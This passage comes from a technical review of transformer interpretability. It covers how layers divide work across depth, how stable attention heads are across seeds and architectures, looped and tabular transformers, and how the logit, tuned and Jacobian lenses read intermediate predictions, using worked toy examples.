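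Both studies also combine many tokens of an answer, and even a difficult solution contains many easy tokens. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied the tuned lens to two 32-layer models and found that words such as "the" become the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs do so closer to layer 20. Such large differences between tokens could easily hide a difference between problems.

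*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test that avoids this. The test uses generated short stories about families. Each story ends with an incomplete sentence, such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the model has to complete it with a single token, such as "daughter". To do so, it has to combine between two and ten relations, with 100 stories for each number. The pretrained models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama families and had up to 14 billion parameters.

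In most of the smaller models, the right answer began to appear in the logit lens at the same layer regardless of the chain's length. In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, it appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones.

Curth and colleagues also used activation patching to find the layers at which information left one position and reached another. They changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original activation at either the changed word or the last position, one layer at a time. In longer stories, information about the relation left the changed word in earlier layers. It also reached the last position in earlier layers on average, but this did not hold in stories with a greater variety of relations. They used at most 30 stories per condition, so the finer differences are uncertain.

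These findings suggest another reason why the depth score stayed flat. A model can use more layers for a harder problem by starting earlier as well as finishing later, and the depth score, as a weighted average, does not change when the range widens equally in both directions. If layers 30 to 50 are equally important for an easy problem and layers 20 to 60 for a hard one, the depth score is 40 in both cases, even though the hard problem uses about twice as many layers.

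Something similar happened when Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories. With longer chains, the trained models began to combine information earlier and finished later. When training changed all the weights, the right answer also became readable later for longer chains, but the models lost their general language ability and did worse on chains of 11 to 15 relations, longer than any in training. When training adjusted only the attention weights, through a small number of added parameters, the models kept both abilities, and the answer became readable at about the same depth for all chains.

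Csordás and colleagues found a similar result. Transformers they trained from scratch on arithmetic used more depth for later steps, whereas further training of Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect. The best reading of the dispute is that pretrained language models adapt their use of depth slightly, that this does not show up in average scores, and that specialised training can make the adaptation much larger. Even slight adaptation matters for inferences from location, because one model can combine two family relations in different layers depending on how long the story is.

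### Distinct stages or gradual refinement

One account of what the layers do is that components have specialised roles and each stage prepares the input for the next. The other, often called iterative inference, is that every layer moves the residual stream slightly towards a better prediction, and neighbouring layers do much the same thing. Lad and colleagues present the accounts as in tension, while *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026), a study of models for tabular data, calls them "non-competing".

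Gradual refinement explains why removing or swapping a middle layer does not break a model, since the remaining layers can make similar adjustments. It also fits the way larger models match smaller ones but take more, smaller steps.

Gradual refinement explains the early layers badly. Gupta and colleagues found that later layers overturn roughly 60% to 80% of the earliest top predictions, but if every layer refined one prediction, the early predictions should resemble the final one. The first layer is also indispensable, which is odd if it makes only one small adjustment among many. Nor does gradual refinement explain why later positions stop using a layer's output once that layer is past the middle.

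Distinct stages account for these observations, and Gupta and colleagues offer causal evidence for two of them. They took the activation at the last position while a model was classifying a sentence's sentiment as "positive" or "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with one of the letters A to D after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. They infer that the model first collects the permitted answers and then chooses among them. The output had to switch at some depth, because an activation inserted at the very end determines it completely. The experiment shows that this depth matched the one at which the tuned lens first ranked the permitted answers on top, but it does not show that the later layers choose among those answers.

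Part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "refinement". Lad and colleagues compared each layer's output in its normal place with its output after a swap, in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. In the first half, when an MLP moved one place earlier, its output was closer to that of the MLP it had replaced than to its own usual output. In the second half, MLPs kept their usual outputs, which were nearly orthogonal to those of their neighbours. They interpret the midpoint as a change from refinement to specialised work, whereas Csordás and colleagues place refinement in the second half.

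The late MLPs may be both specialised and refining. Each one may raise or lower the scores of different tokens, while all of them adjust the same prediction without depending on each other's outputs. In that case, the model tolerates the deletion of a late MLP because the others work independently of it, whereas it tolerates the deletion of an earlier layer because the earlier layers are similar to each other. A deletion experiment alone cannot distinguish between these two causes.

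The label "sharpening" for the final layers is less well supported than the other labels. In the family stories, Curth and colleagues found that almost all models became less certain in their last layers, and that the total probability of family words fell there. They suggest that these layers may improve calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For stories with ten relations, Phi-4-Reasoning ranked the right answer first in up to 50% of cases at intermediate layers but in only 10% at the final layer. This drop may be partly because the prompts lacked the format the model was trained on.

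### What a stage label leaves open

The stage a component belongs to is weak evidence of what that component does. In the best-performing Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a late layer are prediction neurons and 25% are suppression neurons, so about 60% are neither. The corresponding densities in GPT-2 are five to eight times lower, so more than 90% of its late-layer neurons are neither. Suppression neurons are concentrated in late layers, but someone who inferred from a GPT-2 neuron's late location that it suppresses unlikely tokens would usually be wrong.

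Tokens in the same layer can also be at different stages. In *Depth-Wise Inference Dynamics in Transformers*, Nishikawa, Suzuki and Tagawa (2026) stopped attention from bringing in information from other positions, starting at a chosen layer of a GPT-style model. Predictions generally changed less when the starting layer was later, which is partly inevitable because a later start affects fewer layers. But the depth at which predictions stabilised varied between tokens of the same prompt. A head just past that depth for one token may still be supplying context for the next.

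The stages are even less informative about attention heads, since most of the evidence about the second half of the network concerns MLP neurons or whole layers. A label such as "prediction ensembling" does not specify which tokens a head attends to, what it copies from them, or which later components read the result. Some of those components may be many layers away. Csordás and colleagues mapped which layers respond directly to which earlier ones and found that the interacting layers were not necessarily close together.

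A stage label can fit a component's effect without describing how the component produces it. In the invented model that completes "The capital of France is", the MLP of layer 17 has a relative depth of 0.71, which would put it in the prediction ensembling stage. The MLP does raise the logit of "Paris", but it does so by looking up the capital of a country, and Lad and colleagues assign fact retrieval to the previous stage.

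## How well the pattern holds across seeds, architectures and reused layers

If location is evidence of function, the same function should appear at about the same depth when something else about the model changes. The smallest change is to the random seed, which determines a model's initial weights. Two training runs that differ only in seed usually predict text about equally well. If their components still end up in different layers, a layer number from one run is of little use even for models this similar.

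### Training the same model again

Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, looked for previous-token heads, the type of head that supplies induction heads with the preceding token. The study covers nine seeds each of four Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters. It scores each head by the average share of attention that goes to the token just before the current one,

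R = Σ A(i, i − 1) / (n − 1)

where A(i, i − 1) is the attention weight from token i to the one before it, n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and the sum starts at the second token. A head that attended only to the previous token would score 1.

Heads with high scores consistently appeared after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion of the 300 billion training tokens. A single curve for all 36 runs explained 95% of the variation in the score of each run's strongest head. Their locations were less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, heads with high scores tended to form in layer 3 or 4, and their locations varied even more between models of different sizes. Across all heads, the score fell with depth (slope −0.11, standard error 0.005), but there were also signs of a peak in the middle layers, which a straight line cannot represent.

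Trott concludes that these heads are systematic in when they appear but not in where. This contrast depends partly on the units. On the curve, the onset falls between steps 512 and 2,000, a fourfold range, while layers 3 and 4 are adjacent. When Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, only the findings about timing held up. The study measured only where heads attend, not whether the rest of the model uses their output in the same way.

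In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all heads instead of one type. They trained 26 GPT-style architectures from scratch, 50 times each for models with two, four or eight layers and five times each for models with twelve. To score a head's stability, they found the head in the same layer of each other run whose attention weights on 100 prompts were most similar, then averaged these best-match cosine similarities across the runs. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the score was about 1.0 in layer 1 and 0.70 in layer 5. In the models with eight or twelve layers, the least stable layer was usually at a relative depth between 0.4 and 0.8.

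The dip in the middle layers may partly reflect how varied their heads are. Bali and colleagues also found that heads in early and late layers resemble the other heads in their layer more than middle-layer heads do. A head with seven near-copies in its layer is easy to match in another run, whereas a distinctive head can be matched only to its one counterpart.

A head's counterpart in the other model might have moved to another layer, so the researchers repeated the comparison and let each head match any head in that model. Most of the best matches still came from the same layer, though in the middle of the network many came from neighbouring ones. This fits Trott's finding that the location varies between adjacent layers. But letting heads match across layers raised the stability scores only slightly. Many middle heads therefore seem to have no close counterpart anywhere in the other model,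 which leaves no location to compare.

Switching the optimiser from Adam to AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient step, also made heads in the deeper models considerably more stable, and the models predicted almost as well. Longer prompts lowered the scores.

The residual stream was more similar between runs than the heads were, so different sets of heads may add up to similar results. However, the researchers used different measures for the stream and the heads, so the two sets of numbers are not on the same scale. If different heads do add up to similar results, a claim about what is readable at a given depth should be more likely to hold in a new run than a claim about what a particular head does there.

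### Similar heads in models of different sizes

It is harder to establish that two components have the same function when their models differ in size. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models distinguish the meanings of a word such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In the six-layer model, the heads that attended most strongly from "lamb" to the adjective were in layer 3 (relative depth 0.5). In the 410-million-parameter model, which has 24 layers, most were in layers 1 to 4 (below 0.2) and some were in layers 22 to 24 (above 0.9).

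Then they changed the sentences. When "friendly lamb" became "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the small model attended mainly to "of", so it had apparently been attending to the previous token, whatever it was. The other head still attended to "friendly", but neither head reliably attended to the clue when it was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". Several heads in the larger model, including some in layers 1, 4 and 6, attended to the clue whether it was an adjective, a noun or a verb. Heads that look alike on the original sentences can therefore perform different operations, and comparing their depths then doesn't show where the same function is located in each model.

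Ablation had a clear effect only in the small model. Rivière and Trott measured performance by how well distances between a model's vectors for a word predicted people's judgments of how related the word's meanings were. Disabling the attention patterns of the two heads in layer 3 lowered the small model's performance, as a share of its original level, by about 21 percentage points more than disabling two other heads in that layer. In the larger model, disabling the six most promising heads had a very small effect on average and no detectable effect in the layer where performance was best.

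The two groups of heads in the larger model also fit badly with the idea that depth is a single scale from surface features to abstract meaning. So does the finding that relational information peaks at two separate depths in language models with 80 layers. A single rising scale would not explain why this information falls and then rises again. Someone who found it in one layer could not tell from the depth alone which peak it belonged to.

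### Models that read tables

A larger change is to give the transformer a different kind of task. *Is One Layer Enough?* examines six tabular foundation models, which receive a table with some labelled rows and predict the labels of the others. Such models typically train on synthetic tables and do not generate text. The researchers skipped, repeated and swapped layers and measured the effect on 49 two-class datasets.

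In tabular models, skipping an early layer usually did the most harm and skipping a middle or late one did little, much as in language models. Swapping layers generally did more damage than in language models, especially in TabPFN(v2). The comparison is rough because the figures for language models come from other studies that used different measures, but it suggests that layers in tabular models depend more on getting their input from the right preceding layer.

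The study finds counterparts to the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed, but they are distributed differently over the layers. The counterpart of prediction ensembling is clearly visible in only two of the six models. Early layers mainly convert the encoded table into a form that later layers can use, and how much converting they have to do depends on the encoder. TabICL, for example, runs six smaller transformer layers over the columns and rows before the twelve that the study counts, and it tolerates the loss of an early layer better than most of the other models. Its "layer 1" comes after much of the work that layer 1 does in other models, so a layer's number and relative depth also depend on where the researcher starts counting.

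Removing the last layer tends to hurt language models noticeably, but it hurt the tabular models less when they sorted rows into classes. When the task was to predict a number, however, the last layer became important in the TabPFN models. The researchers suggest that this is because the model must then distinguish up to 5,000 possible ranges of values. Language models also choose among many thousands of tokens, so the last layer's importance may depend on the number of possible outputs as well as on its position.

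*When Does Depth Help?* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer model, TabPFN-3, by shuffling or reversing the order of its 24 main layers. Average accuracy across 60 datasets fell from 80.6% to 65.0% with the layers shuffled and to 68.2% with them reversed. The original order was better than the shuffled one on 58 of the datasets. Both changes are much harsher than swapping two neighbouring layers, so the size of the drop does not show that TabPFN-3 depends on order more than language models do.

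The experiment is more informative about what the last layers do. Gong and colleagues counted how many principal directions it takes to capture 90% of the variation in the model's vectors. This number rises in the early layers, stays high through the middle and falls sharply near the end, so here too the change is not in one direction. The highest count was 1.94 times the final one in the original order, 1.05 times after the layers were shuffled and 1.01 times after they were reversed. The layers that normally compress the representation have the same weights in all three cases, but the compression almost disappears when other layers produce their input. Other layers placed in the final positions do not produce the compression either.

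### When the same layer runs at several depths

In an ordinary transformer, each layer's weights run at only one depth, so it is hard to separate the effect of the weights from that of their position. Looped transformers make this possible by running the same block of layers several times, feeding the output of each pass into the next. If a four-layer block runs eight times, its second layer performs steps 2, 6, 10 and so on up to 30 of a 32-step computation, at relative depths from 0.06 to 0.94.

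Unless the designers supply the step number as an input, a layer's output depends only on its weights and the vectors it receives. Depth can therefore affect the layer's role only by shaping its weights during training or by changing the vectors that reach it. In a looped model, every pass uses the same weights, so any change in behaviour between passes must come from the incoming vectors.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares four looped models. In three of them, the stream after any given layer soon becomes almost the same in every pass. Different layers settle on different states, so the stream repeats the same cycle. The layers' attention patterns must then settle too. The paper includes a proof that a layer's attention weights change between successive passes by at most a constant times the change in its inputs, where the constant depends on the size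 of the layer's weights and inputs. The fourth model, Ouro, does not settle, but its attention patterns remain similar over eight passes.

Each pass through the reused layers repeats stages like those in ordinary models. In Ouro, attention spreads out and narrows over a single pass much as it does over the whole depth of a Llama model, even though Ouro learned this from scratch. The right answer also becomes harder to read with the logit lens at the start of each later pass and easier again towards its end. A layer three quarters of the way through the whole computation may therefore do the work of an early stage.

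Which stages recur depends on what lies outside the loop. Developers made some of the models by converting ordinary language models to loop only a middle block. In these, the first and last stages stay in the layers before and after the block, and the loop repeats the stages in between. Huginn-0125 is an exception, since its stages don't resemble those of any ordinary model in the comparison. The researchers attribute this to its normalising the stream at every layer.

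Reused layers can start to behave differently even though their weights stay the same. When Ouro runs for more passes than it did in training, its stages drift away from their usual pattern. To test whether instability of the stream causes this, the researchers trained small models in which a number, ρ, sets how much of the stream carries over from one pass to the next. Leaving aside what the layers add, a disturbance in the stream shrinks to a quarter of its size in each pass if ρ is 0.25, and to about a millionth after ten passes. If ρ is 1, it does not shrink at all. Training used at most 16 passes. In tests with up to 128, the model with ρ = 0.25 kept its attention profile, while the profile of the model with ρ = 1 drifted and its predictions became worse. In the later passes, the layers of the ρ = 1 model were no longer receiving the kind of input they had been trained on.

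### Changing the state and keeping the weights

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, intervened on the incoming state directly. They trained small transformers that run three layers repeatedly. Each input names a starting entity and a list of relations, which the model has to apply in order, for example to find the employer of someone's sister. They trained the models on inputs with at most 11 relations and tested them on inputs with more.

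In one design, the model holds the current entity at the position where it will give the answer, and each pass applies the next relation to it. Replacing the vector at that position with one from another input made the model apply the original input's next relation to the other input's entity. Replacing the vectors at the relation tokens instead made it apply a different relation. The same layers can therefore carry out different steps of the task, depending on what the stream contains.

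The stream also indicates which relations the model has yet to use. Liang and colleagues calculated the average difference between a relation's vectors just before the model used it and two passes later. They then replaced the vectors of the fourteenth relation, which lies beyond the training range, with the later, "used" version. The model tended to skip that relation, and its accuracy on that step fell from 93.8% to 9.4%. Adding the average difference brought accuracy back to 93.8%, while adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

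Whether a layer's role follows its weights or its input depends partly on how narrowly we describe the role. "Apply the next unused relation to the current entity" fits every pass because of the weights, while "find the employer" fits only the pass in which the stream marks that relation as next. Stage labels such as "feature engineering" are even broader, which may partly explain why they seem so constant across passes.

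A second looped design solves the same problems by passing intermediate results along the relation tokens, so that each result becomes readable one token further on, whereas the first updates the entity at one position. Two transformers with three looped layers each, trained on the same task, can therefore learn different algorithms. The comparison does not show what caused this, because the designs differ in several respects, including whether the model receives the original input again in every pass.

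### Repeating and copying layers

Separate layers may not need separate roles if one layer can do what several layers do. *Is One Layer Enough?* tests this by comparing a small six-layer tabular model with two single-layer versions, one that runs its layer once and one that runs it six times. The looped version had roughly a fifth of the six-layer model's parameters and performed about as well, while the version that ran its layer once did clearly worse. On these tasks, the model needed six steps of computation, but the steps could all use the same weights.

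Gong and colleagues replaced the layers of TabPFN-3 with repeated applications of one of them, and accuracy on ten datasets fell by an average of 8.8 percentage points. This is compatible with the looped model's results, because that model learned during training to process its own layer's output, while each layer of TabPFN-3 had learned to process the output of a different one. A single repeated operation can solve a task, but an ordinary model may not solve it that way.

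Depth-grown models are an intermediate case. Their training starts with a shallow network and adds layers, often by copying existing ones in the middle, and the copies then train separately. In the finished models, researchers can swap middle blocks with only a modest loss of performance, even though the blocks have different weights. This makes the exact position of a middle block weak evidence about its role, and it suggests that how a model was trained can affect how much a layer's position reveals about its function.

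### What can be carried over to another model

Trott distinguishes five ways components of two models can correspond. They can have the same function, form at the same time in training, occupy similar positions, interact with other components in the same way, or have a similar geometry in weight or activation space. Probably only the first is necessary for saying that they do the same thing.

An algorithm found in one model is a reasonable hypothesis about another, but the two looped designs show that it needs testing. If the algorithm carries over, so does the order of its steps. For example, previous-token heads run before the induction heads that rely on them. In a looped model, the order of execution can differ from the order of the layers, because a head in the first layer of the block can read the output of a head in the third layer on the next pass.

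A mechanism may not appear in the same layer even when the same model is trained from another seed. At best, its relative depth suggests where to start looking. Someone looking for the previous-token head in a new run of the smallest Pythia model would sensibly start with layers 3 and 4, but would still have to check what the heads there attend to and which later components use their output.

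## Reading predictions at intermediate layers

Many of the results so far place a step of a computation at the layer where its output becomes readable. In the family stories, for example, the right answer begins to appear in the logit lens at a certain layer. That layer depends on the decoder as well as on the model, and the same answer can become readable many layers earlier with one decoder than with another.

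### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens comes from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a blog post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist. A model with N layers normally applies its unembedding matrix W_U only to the final vector, which is

h_N = hₙ + (aₙ₊₁ + mₙ₊₁) + … + (a_N + m_N)

for any intermediate layer n. The logit lens drops everything after hₙ and computes

logit lens(hₙ) = W_U norm(hₙ)

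where norm is the model's final layer normalisation. After the softmax, the result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

In the largest GPT-2 model, which has 48 layers, readings at the earliest layers were often nonsense, but later ones approached the final prediction, usually well before the last layer. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top prediction at some layers was "oreceptor" before it changed to "oregressive".

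The logit lens works better on some models than on others. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in BLOOM 560M and OPT 125M its top prediction was often the current token instead of a plausible next one. In GPT-Neo 2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens over others. At most layers, the KL divergence between the lens's average prediction and the model's average final prediction, both taken over many texts, was 4 to 5 bits. The same measure gives only 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of the 160-million- and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models.

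Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix Aₙ and a learned vector bₙ for each layer:

tuned lens(hₙ) = logit lens(Aₙhₙ + bₙ)

The vector bₙ makes up for what the later layers add on average, and the matrix Aₙ translates the coordinates of layer n into those of the final layer. Training leaves the model itself unchanged. It starts with a correction that does nothing, so the tuned lens begins as a logit lens, and then adjusts Aₙ and bₙ to minimise the average over many texts of

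D(P ‖ Qₙ)

where P is the model's final distribution and Qₙ is the lens's distribution at layer n. The target is the model's own prediction, not the word that actually came next, so the lens has no incentive to learn facts that the model lacks. In the tests by Belrose and colleagues, the tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted text much better.

A probe learns from labels that the experimenter supplies, so it can test for properties that no single token expresses, such as which sense of "bank" a sentence uses. A decoder that learns more can detect more properties, but it also becomes harder to tell whether the model or the decoder computed them.

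### An answer in the wrong coordinates

nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that twice contains the phrase "when people say plasma" and stopped it just before the second "plasma". The model predicted the word correctly, but the logit lens ranked it low until the very last layers. Perhaps the model retrieved the word only then. Or perhaps it had the word earlier, in a form that the unembedding matrix does not read.

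A small invented model shows how the second case can arise. It has eight layers and a stream of only two numbers, and it answers questions about the capitals of France and Italy. Leaving out normalisation, its output map reads only the first number:

logit of "Paris" − logit of "Rome" = (1, 0) · h

Layer 3 recalls the capital but writes it along (0, 1), so that the stream becomes (0, 3) for Paris and (0, −3) for Rome. Layers 4 and 5 add nothing. Layer 6 rotates the vector by a quarter turn, which it does in the French case by adding (3, −3). For a question about France, the logit lens therefore gives

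after layer 3: (1, 0) · (0, 3) = 0, so "Paris" has 50%

after layer 6: (1, 0) · (3, 0) = 3, so "Paris" has 95%

The logit lens first shows the answer at layer 6, though the residual stream already contained it at layer 3. Someone who relied on the lens would conclude that layer 6 recalls the fact, when it only moves a number already in the stream. Ablating layer 6 would not expose the mistake, because the logit difference would return to zero and the answer would disappear, just as they would if layer 6 did recall the fact. Patching the stream after layer 4 with the one from a question about Italy would change the answer to "Rome", which would show that the stream already contains something that determines the answer by that point.

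A tuned lens can undo the rotation. With b₃ = 0 and a matrix A₃ whose rows are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), it turns (0, 3) into (3, 0) and reproduces the final prediction at layer 3. A linear probe would also find the capital there. Both would fail if layer 3 stored the capital in a form that only a nonlinear function could decode.

Two features of real models discourage large rotations of their vectors. As nostalgebraist points out, each layer adds to the residual stream instead of replacing it, which makes it easy to keep the same coordinates, and weight decay favours many small changes over one large one. Belrose and colleagues nevertheless found that the pattern of variation in the stream drifts with depth. A correction trained for one layer usually worked only modestly worse on nearby layers, which suggests that the coordinates mostly change gradually.

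### An answer the model has not yet computed

A tuned lens can also show an answer too early. In the 24-layer invented model from the first section, layer 10 adds a marker for "capital city" at the last position, layer 14 copies "France" there, and the MLP of layer 17 combines the two into "Paris". A tuned lens at layer 14 cannot look up a capital, but it can add the separate effects of the marker and "France" on each token's logit. Suppose it has learned to raise the logit of every capital by 2 when the marker is present, and the logits of "Paris" and "Lyon" by 2 when "France" is present. Then "Paris" gets 4, while "Rome" and "Lyon" get 2 each. Among these three tokens, the lens gives "Paris" a probability of 79%, three layers before the MLP produces it.

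The training objective rewards this because it measures only how closely the lens matches the model's final prediction. With the model's output as the target, the lens won't learn capitals that the model doesn't know, but it can still learn to predict what the later layers will do. If it does, the association between France and Paris is in A₁₄ rather than in the activation.

Belrose and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens relies on the same features as the model. They fixed the stream's component along one direction at its average value and measured how much the outputs of the lens and the model changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction strongly affected the lens without also affecting the model. This is good evidence that the lens does not use features the model ignores, but it does not rule out that the lens produces an answer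 before the model has computed it. In the example, erasing the "France" direction would remove the "Paris" prediction from both the lens and the model, and replacing "France" with "Italy" would change both predictions to "Rome", even if the model had not yet computed the capital at that layer.

There is some evidence that tuned lenses show predictions before the model has computed them. Barez and colleagues report that the tuned lens skips intermediate computation more than the logit lens does. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes the same problem for prompts that require an unstated intermediate step. For "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the lens might show Yoko Ono at a layer where the model has only identified John Lennon.

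A newer method, the Jacobian lens, tries to avoid this by measuring influence instead of fitting predictions. It calculates how a small change in the stream at layer n would change the final vectors at the same and later positions, and averages this over many texts:

Jₙ = E[∂h_N / ∂hₙ]

The reading is then W_U norm(Jₙhₙ). In the rotation example, Jₙ includes the effect of layer 6, so this lens would also give "Paris" at layer 3. Barez and colleagues report that its readings in Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the depth and noisy before that. An average effect over many texts also may not hold for a particular prompt. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses the method but treats its readings as descriptions, not as evidence that the model uses the information.

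### How far apart the dates can be

In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, Oskin (2026) found a model's predicted word six layers earlier with the tuned lens than with the logit lens. The model has 12 layers, numbered from 0 to 11, and its units behave like logical operations on values between 0 and 1, which makes them easier to interpret. It completes "It was the best of times, it was the" with "worst". When Oskin decoded what each layer writes, the logit lens showed words such as "best" and "worst" only from layer 9 onwards. The tuned lens showed "worst" in the output of the layer 3 MLP and "opposite" as the top word for the layer 5 MLP. Oskin concludes that the middle layers compute an antonym and the last layers settle on the word.

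The choice of lens does not explain the whole gap. All the logit lens readings come from the last position, whereas each tuned lens reading comes from the position that gave the most relevant words. Searching several positions makes finding relevant words at an early layer more likely with any decoder. The tuned lens readings are also inconsistent. "Worst" was the last of five words listed for the MLP of layer 3, behind "confusion" and "frustration", and the lists for layers 4 and 6 contain words like "contract" and "veto". All these readings come from a single prompt in a model trained once.

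A broader measurement from the same model is more convincing. In the middle layers, the logit lens had a decoding accuracy of 5% to 8%, while a learned linear lens reached 30% to 36%. So the logit lens misses much of the linearly readable information in those layers, regardless of which layer is the right one for "worst".

In *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass*, Gupta, Sethi and Kumar (2026) compared the logit lens with a linear probe on TabPFN v2, one of the tabular models discussed earlier, using simple formulas such as z = a·b + c. The probe recovered z almost perfectly from layer 5, but the logit lens converged on the right value only around layer 8. Gupta et al. infer that the model computes the answer early and then uses several layers to convert it into the output format, much like layer 6 in the rotation example.

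*TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* also found that, by layer 5, probes could recover a·b and c from the same token. Since z is the sum of these two, a linear probe for z could do the last addition itself. The early reading of z therefore fits both a model that has finished the calculation and one that still has to add a·b and c. An experimenter might separate the two cases by changing the activation in a way that alters the probe's reading of z but not the readings of a·b and c, and then checking whether the output changes to match. The paper leaves interventions to future work.

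### Do early layers guess?

Gupta and colleagues also gave four language models the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and examined which tokens the earliest layers predicted. At the first layer of Pythia 6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most frequent tokens in more than 75% of cases, compared with 33% at the final layer. Later layers overturned most of these predictions, and almost all first-layer predictions of tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent. They call this pattern "guess-then-refine". They argue that early layers predict frequent words because they have little information about the context, and that later layers replace these with words that fit.

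In the early layers, the logit lens shows mostly rare tokens, whereas the tuned lens shows frequent words. Gupta and colleagues reasonably distrust the logit lens at those layers, but the disagreement raises the question of whether the frequent words come from the model or from the tuned lens.

The frequent words that the lens shows at early layers could come from the lens itself. Suppose an activation contains no information about the next word. The lens then minimizes its training loss by always outputting the average of the model's final distributions. If "the" has the highest average probability, say 5%, it will be the lens's top prediction every time. The lens would therefore show frequent words being replaced by specific ones even if the early layers predicted nothing.

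Gupta and colleagues ran two controls for such a bias. In the first, the average probability the lens gives each token matched the average at the final layer. This shows that the lens doesn't exaggerate frequent tokens overall, but the training objective produces such a match whether or not the activations are informative. In the second, stronger control, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss reduced by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in early layers. A lens that learned each token's frequency separately should have stopped predicting it. But Aₙ and bₙ act on the whole stream, so training on similar words such as "a" could still raise the probability of "the". Gupta and colleagues also tested only this one token.

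A biased lens would not have to favour frequent tokens at every layer, as has been argued, because it needs to fall back on token frequencies only where the activation gives it little usable information. The safest conclusion is that early layers contain little that a linear map can turn into a specific prediction, which leaves open whether the model itself is making a prediction at those layers.

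A lens that outputs "the" by default will also match the final prediction from the start whenever that prediction is "the", so part of the gap between "the" around layer 5 and nouns around layer 20 may come from the lens. The default explains less about multi-token answers. In three-token answers such as "New York City", the first token became the top prediction around layer 27 of Pythia 6.9B, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. The earlier tokens make the later ones easier to predict.

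The patching experiment that supports the two-phase account of multiple-choice questions doesn't depend on a lens. In three of the four models, the tuned lens placed the transition between the phases at about the same depth as patching did. In Llama 3 8B it placed the transition too late, because the transition was strictly defined and other tokens ranked near the top alongside the permitted answers. "Neutral" stayed there in the sentiment task, and lower-case letters sometimes appeared there in the multiple-choice task.

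### Readable early, suppressed late

An answer can also become readable and then fail to reach the output. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, asked Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters how many times a letter occurs in a word. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models did little better than chance. Qwen 2.5 3B almost always answered "1", while Llama 3.2 3B spread its answers about evenly. Yet linear probes at the last token of the word recovered the right count more than 80% of the time in most layers. The probes were tested on words they had not been trained on, and they recovered the count even when the model's answer was wrong.

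To find where the wrong answer takes over, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to prompts that the models got wrong. At each depth they computed

Δ = P(the model's eventual answer) − P(the correct answer)

In Qwen 2.5 3B, this gap grew by about 4 percentage points in the second-to-last MLP, 9 in the last layer's attention and 8 in the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the late growth, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. The researchers conclude that the models encode the right count and that a few late components suppress it.

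A growing gap is weak evidence of suppression, though. Because the sample contains only wrong answers, the gap has to be positive at the end. It also grows whenever the model becomes more certain. Suppose there are only two tokens, the wrong one with a logit of 2 and the right one with a logit of 1. If a layer doubles both logits, the gap in probability rises from 46 to 76 percentage points, even though the layer has raised the right token's logit.

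The probes don't show that the model had counted the letters. Each probe dealt with a single letter and may have combined information about the word's spelling into a count that the model never computed. In Qwen 2.5 3B, accuracy was lower at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to answer. So part of the failure may happen when information moves between positions, before any late component could suppress it.

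Patching gives the claim some independent support. Datta and colleagues changed the word or letter in a prompt and then inserted activations from the original run. Activations from a useful component should usually move the output back towards the original answer, but those from one head in the last layer of Qwen 2.5 3B moved it 10% to 15% further away. This head seems to work against the right answer, but the test does not establish that it causes the model's errors, because it used only prompts where the right count already scored above the average of the main alternatives.

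Late suppression can be part of doing the task correctly. Belrose and colleagues gave BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models prompts containing examples with wrong labels. The tuned lens's predictions were most accurate at an early layer and fell to chance by the end. The later layers may have been following the examples, as a model that learns from its prompt should. Harmful and appropriate suppression look much the same in the readings, because in both the right answer is present and then disappears. Whether the late layers are interfering with the task or carrying it out depends on what the prompt asks for.

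### What an onset layer measures

An onset layer is the first layer at which a given decoder, at a given position, ranks an answer above a chosen threshold. Definitions differ even for the same decoder. Gupta and colleagues mainly record when a token first reaches a certain rank, while Belrose and colleagues record when the top prediction stops changing. If a token becomes the top prediction at layer 12, loses that rank at layer 15, then returns to the top at layer 20 and stays there, its onset is layer 12 by the first definition and layer 20 by the second.

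The layer at which the right answer becomes the top prediction may contribute no more to it than other layers do. Suppose a rival token has a logit of 5.5 throughout, while the right answer's logit starts at 0 and each of the first ten layers adds 1 to it. The right answer takes the lead at layer 6, even though layer 6 adds the same amount as each of the other nine.

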